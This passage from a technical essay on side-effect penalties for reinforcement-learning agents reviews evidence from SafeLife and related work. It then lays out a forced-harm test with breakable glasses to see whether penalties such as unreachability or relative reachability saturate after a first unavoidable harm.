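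SafeLife's levels contain many green patterns, so they could be used to test how an agent behaves as damage mounts, but the agents in this experiment did little damage. By the paper's rule of thumb, disturbing one pattern adds about 4 to the score, so even the unpenalized agent in the table disturbed only about one per episode. The experiment is good evidence that AUP makes an agent less likely to disturb the first pattern. But the score is measured only once, at the end of the episode, so it can't show whether an agent that has disturbed one pattern takes less care with the next.

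### After the first harm

No published experiment seems to have forced an agent to cause one unavoidable harm and then measured how much more harm it did. Recent work on language-model agents addresses the question indirectly, in two ways.

Li and Shi counted productive commands as well as destructive ones. Their penalized agent issued about 13 productive commands per episode, and the unpenalized one about 4. The penalized agent issued about one destructive command for every 20 productive ones, while the unpenalized agent issued nearly as many destructive commands as productive ones. These counts rule out the explanation that the penalized agent was safe because it did nothing, but they don't separate an episode's first destructive command from later ones.

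Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalize an agent whenever an action returns text it has already seen in the same episode. In a text-based household game, they assume that every impossible action returns the same failure message. The first failure therefore brings no penalty and every later one brings the full penalty, which is the reverse of saturation. The method reduced invalid and repeated actions. But an impossible action only wastes a move and does no harm, because it leaves the game unchanged.

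In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri criticize the evidence for relative reachability because it comes from a few small environments. The criticism is fair, though they ran no experiments themselves. They also note that these methods need a warm-up period in which the agent explores and learns its reachabilities or attainable utilities. In a test of saturation, the warm-up must therefore include rooms where something is already broken, because otherwise the agent's estimates for those rooms are guesses.

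### A test with one forced harm

The following test uses a simulated room, a job with a known reward and a few dozen glasses that break independently.

1. Log every broken glass in a count that has no maximum and that the agent's reward doesn't use.
2. Force one irreversible harm by scripting the agent's first action or by giving it a job that requires the harm. Don't just start the episode with a broken glass. Under a starting-state baseline, that glass becomes part of the baseline and the penalty starts from zero.
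3. Offer one further harm per episode, with a known gain over the careful alternative. Use gains well below and well above the weighted penalty that the formula predicts.
4. Vary the size of the harm as well, with one, two, four or eight glasses in the path of a single movement.
5. Make the same offers in a fresh room, after one forced harm, after several, and after damage that somebody else caused.
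6. Repeat everything with the weight at zero, at half its planned value, at the planned value and at double. Train new agents for each weight, and include forced harms in the training.
7. For each condition, record the task reward, the damage per point gained from the offers, and the smallest gain for which the agent accepts each size of harm.
8. Finally, put many offers in one episode. An agent that refuses each of them separately may still break everything if it plans ahead.

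Place the offers before the end of the job, since the last action of an episode can hide damage from the penalty.

The number of separately trained agents matters more than the number of episodes. If none of 20 agents accepts a harmful offer, the true share that would accept could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit falls to 6% with 50 agents and to 1% with about 300.

### Reading the results

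Suppose the agent gets five offers in separate episodes, each to break one glass, for gains of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. The table shows how many glasses a score-maximizing agent would break over the five episodes and how many points it would gain. The calculation assumes a fixed starting-state baseline and a program that subtracts only the latest change in the penalty.

| Penalty | Fresh room | After one forced harm | Fresh room, double weight | After one forced harm, double weight |
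|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, weight 3 | 2 for 12 | 5 for 15.5 | 1 for 8 | 5 for 15.5 |
| Relative reachability, weight 6 | 2 for 12 | 3 for 14 | 1 for 8 | 2 for 12 |
| 1 per glass, weight 3 | 2 for 12 | 2 for 12 | 1 for 8 | 1 for 8 |
| 1 per glass, weight 0.3 | 5 for 15.5 | 5 for 15.5 | 4 for 15 | 4 for 15 |
| 1 per glass, weight 30 | 0 for 0 | 0 for 0 | 0 for 0 | 0 for 0 |

When the penalty has saturated, the agent's behavior changes after the forced harm, and no penalty weight can reverse the change. The unreachability agent goes from 0.17 glasses per point to 0.32 and accepts every offer, however small the gain. Doubling the weight makes it more careful in the fresh room but has no effect after the forced harm, so the remedy is to change the measure or the baseline.

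An agent whose penalty weight is too small is careless from the start. The agent in the fourth row accepts all five offers in both rooms, so after the forced harm it makes the same choices as the saturated agent. Their choices in the fresh room distinguish them, as does doubling the weight, which makes the fourth-row agent refuse the smallest offer in both rooms.

Relative reachability falls between these cases. After the forced harm, its agent will do further damage for a smaller gain, but a heavier penalty weight still changes its behavior. It then depends on the job whether any weight can protect the glasses and still let the agent do the job. Repeating the test after two, three and four forced harms would show how quickly the protection weakens.

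The last row could mean that the penalty works or that the agent is paralyzed, depending on whether the agent still completes its job while refusing all five offers. In a sweep over weights, paralysis looks like the lower half of the SafeLife table, where damage and reward fall together and damage per point stays level or rises.

An agent may do nothing because the penalty's weight rose too quickly, even if the final weight suits the job. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns in its appendix that an agent facing a heavy penalty too early has no time to adapt and settles on doing nothing. The study therefore raised the weight gradually from 0.001. A designer can check for this problem by calculating whether the careful plan scores higher than idling. If it does and the agent still idles, raising the weight more slowly may fix it.

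The offers of different sizes reveal ceilings that apply to each action separately. With the stepwise baseline, the unreachability measure and a penalty weight of 5, an agent refuses to break one glass for 2 points but sweeps eight off the table for 16, because the penalty for either action is 5. Under a linear penalty of the same weight, the penalty for the eight glasses would be 40, and the agent would refuse both offers.

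### Checking that the penalty is still acting

An agent can leave the glasses alone for reasons unrelated to the penalty, as in the sushi world. The runs with a penalty weight of zero test for this. If agents in those runs break as few glasses as the penalized ones, the penalty did not reduce the breakage.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) shows why such a control is useful. In its simulated rescue task, an agent that ignored all rules did badly at its assigned job. Crossing hazardous areas broke a rule and also slowed the agent down. When the experimenters removed the delay and left the rule in place, the same agent completed its assigned task every time, so its earlier failures came from the delay and not from breaking the rule.

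A tester can also log, for every offer, the weighted penalty that would follow from accepting it and from refusing it. If the two are equal, the penalty can't have influenced the choice, however large it is. In the sushi world, such a log would have shown the maximum penalty at every step and no difference between the routes.

The agent also has to gain something from causing further damage, or avoiding it doesn't show that the penalty works. The sushi agent gained nothing by taking the dish, so it could pass even with a penalty that no longer increased with further damage.
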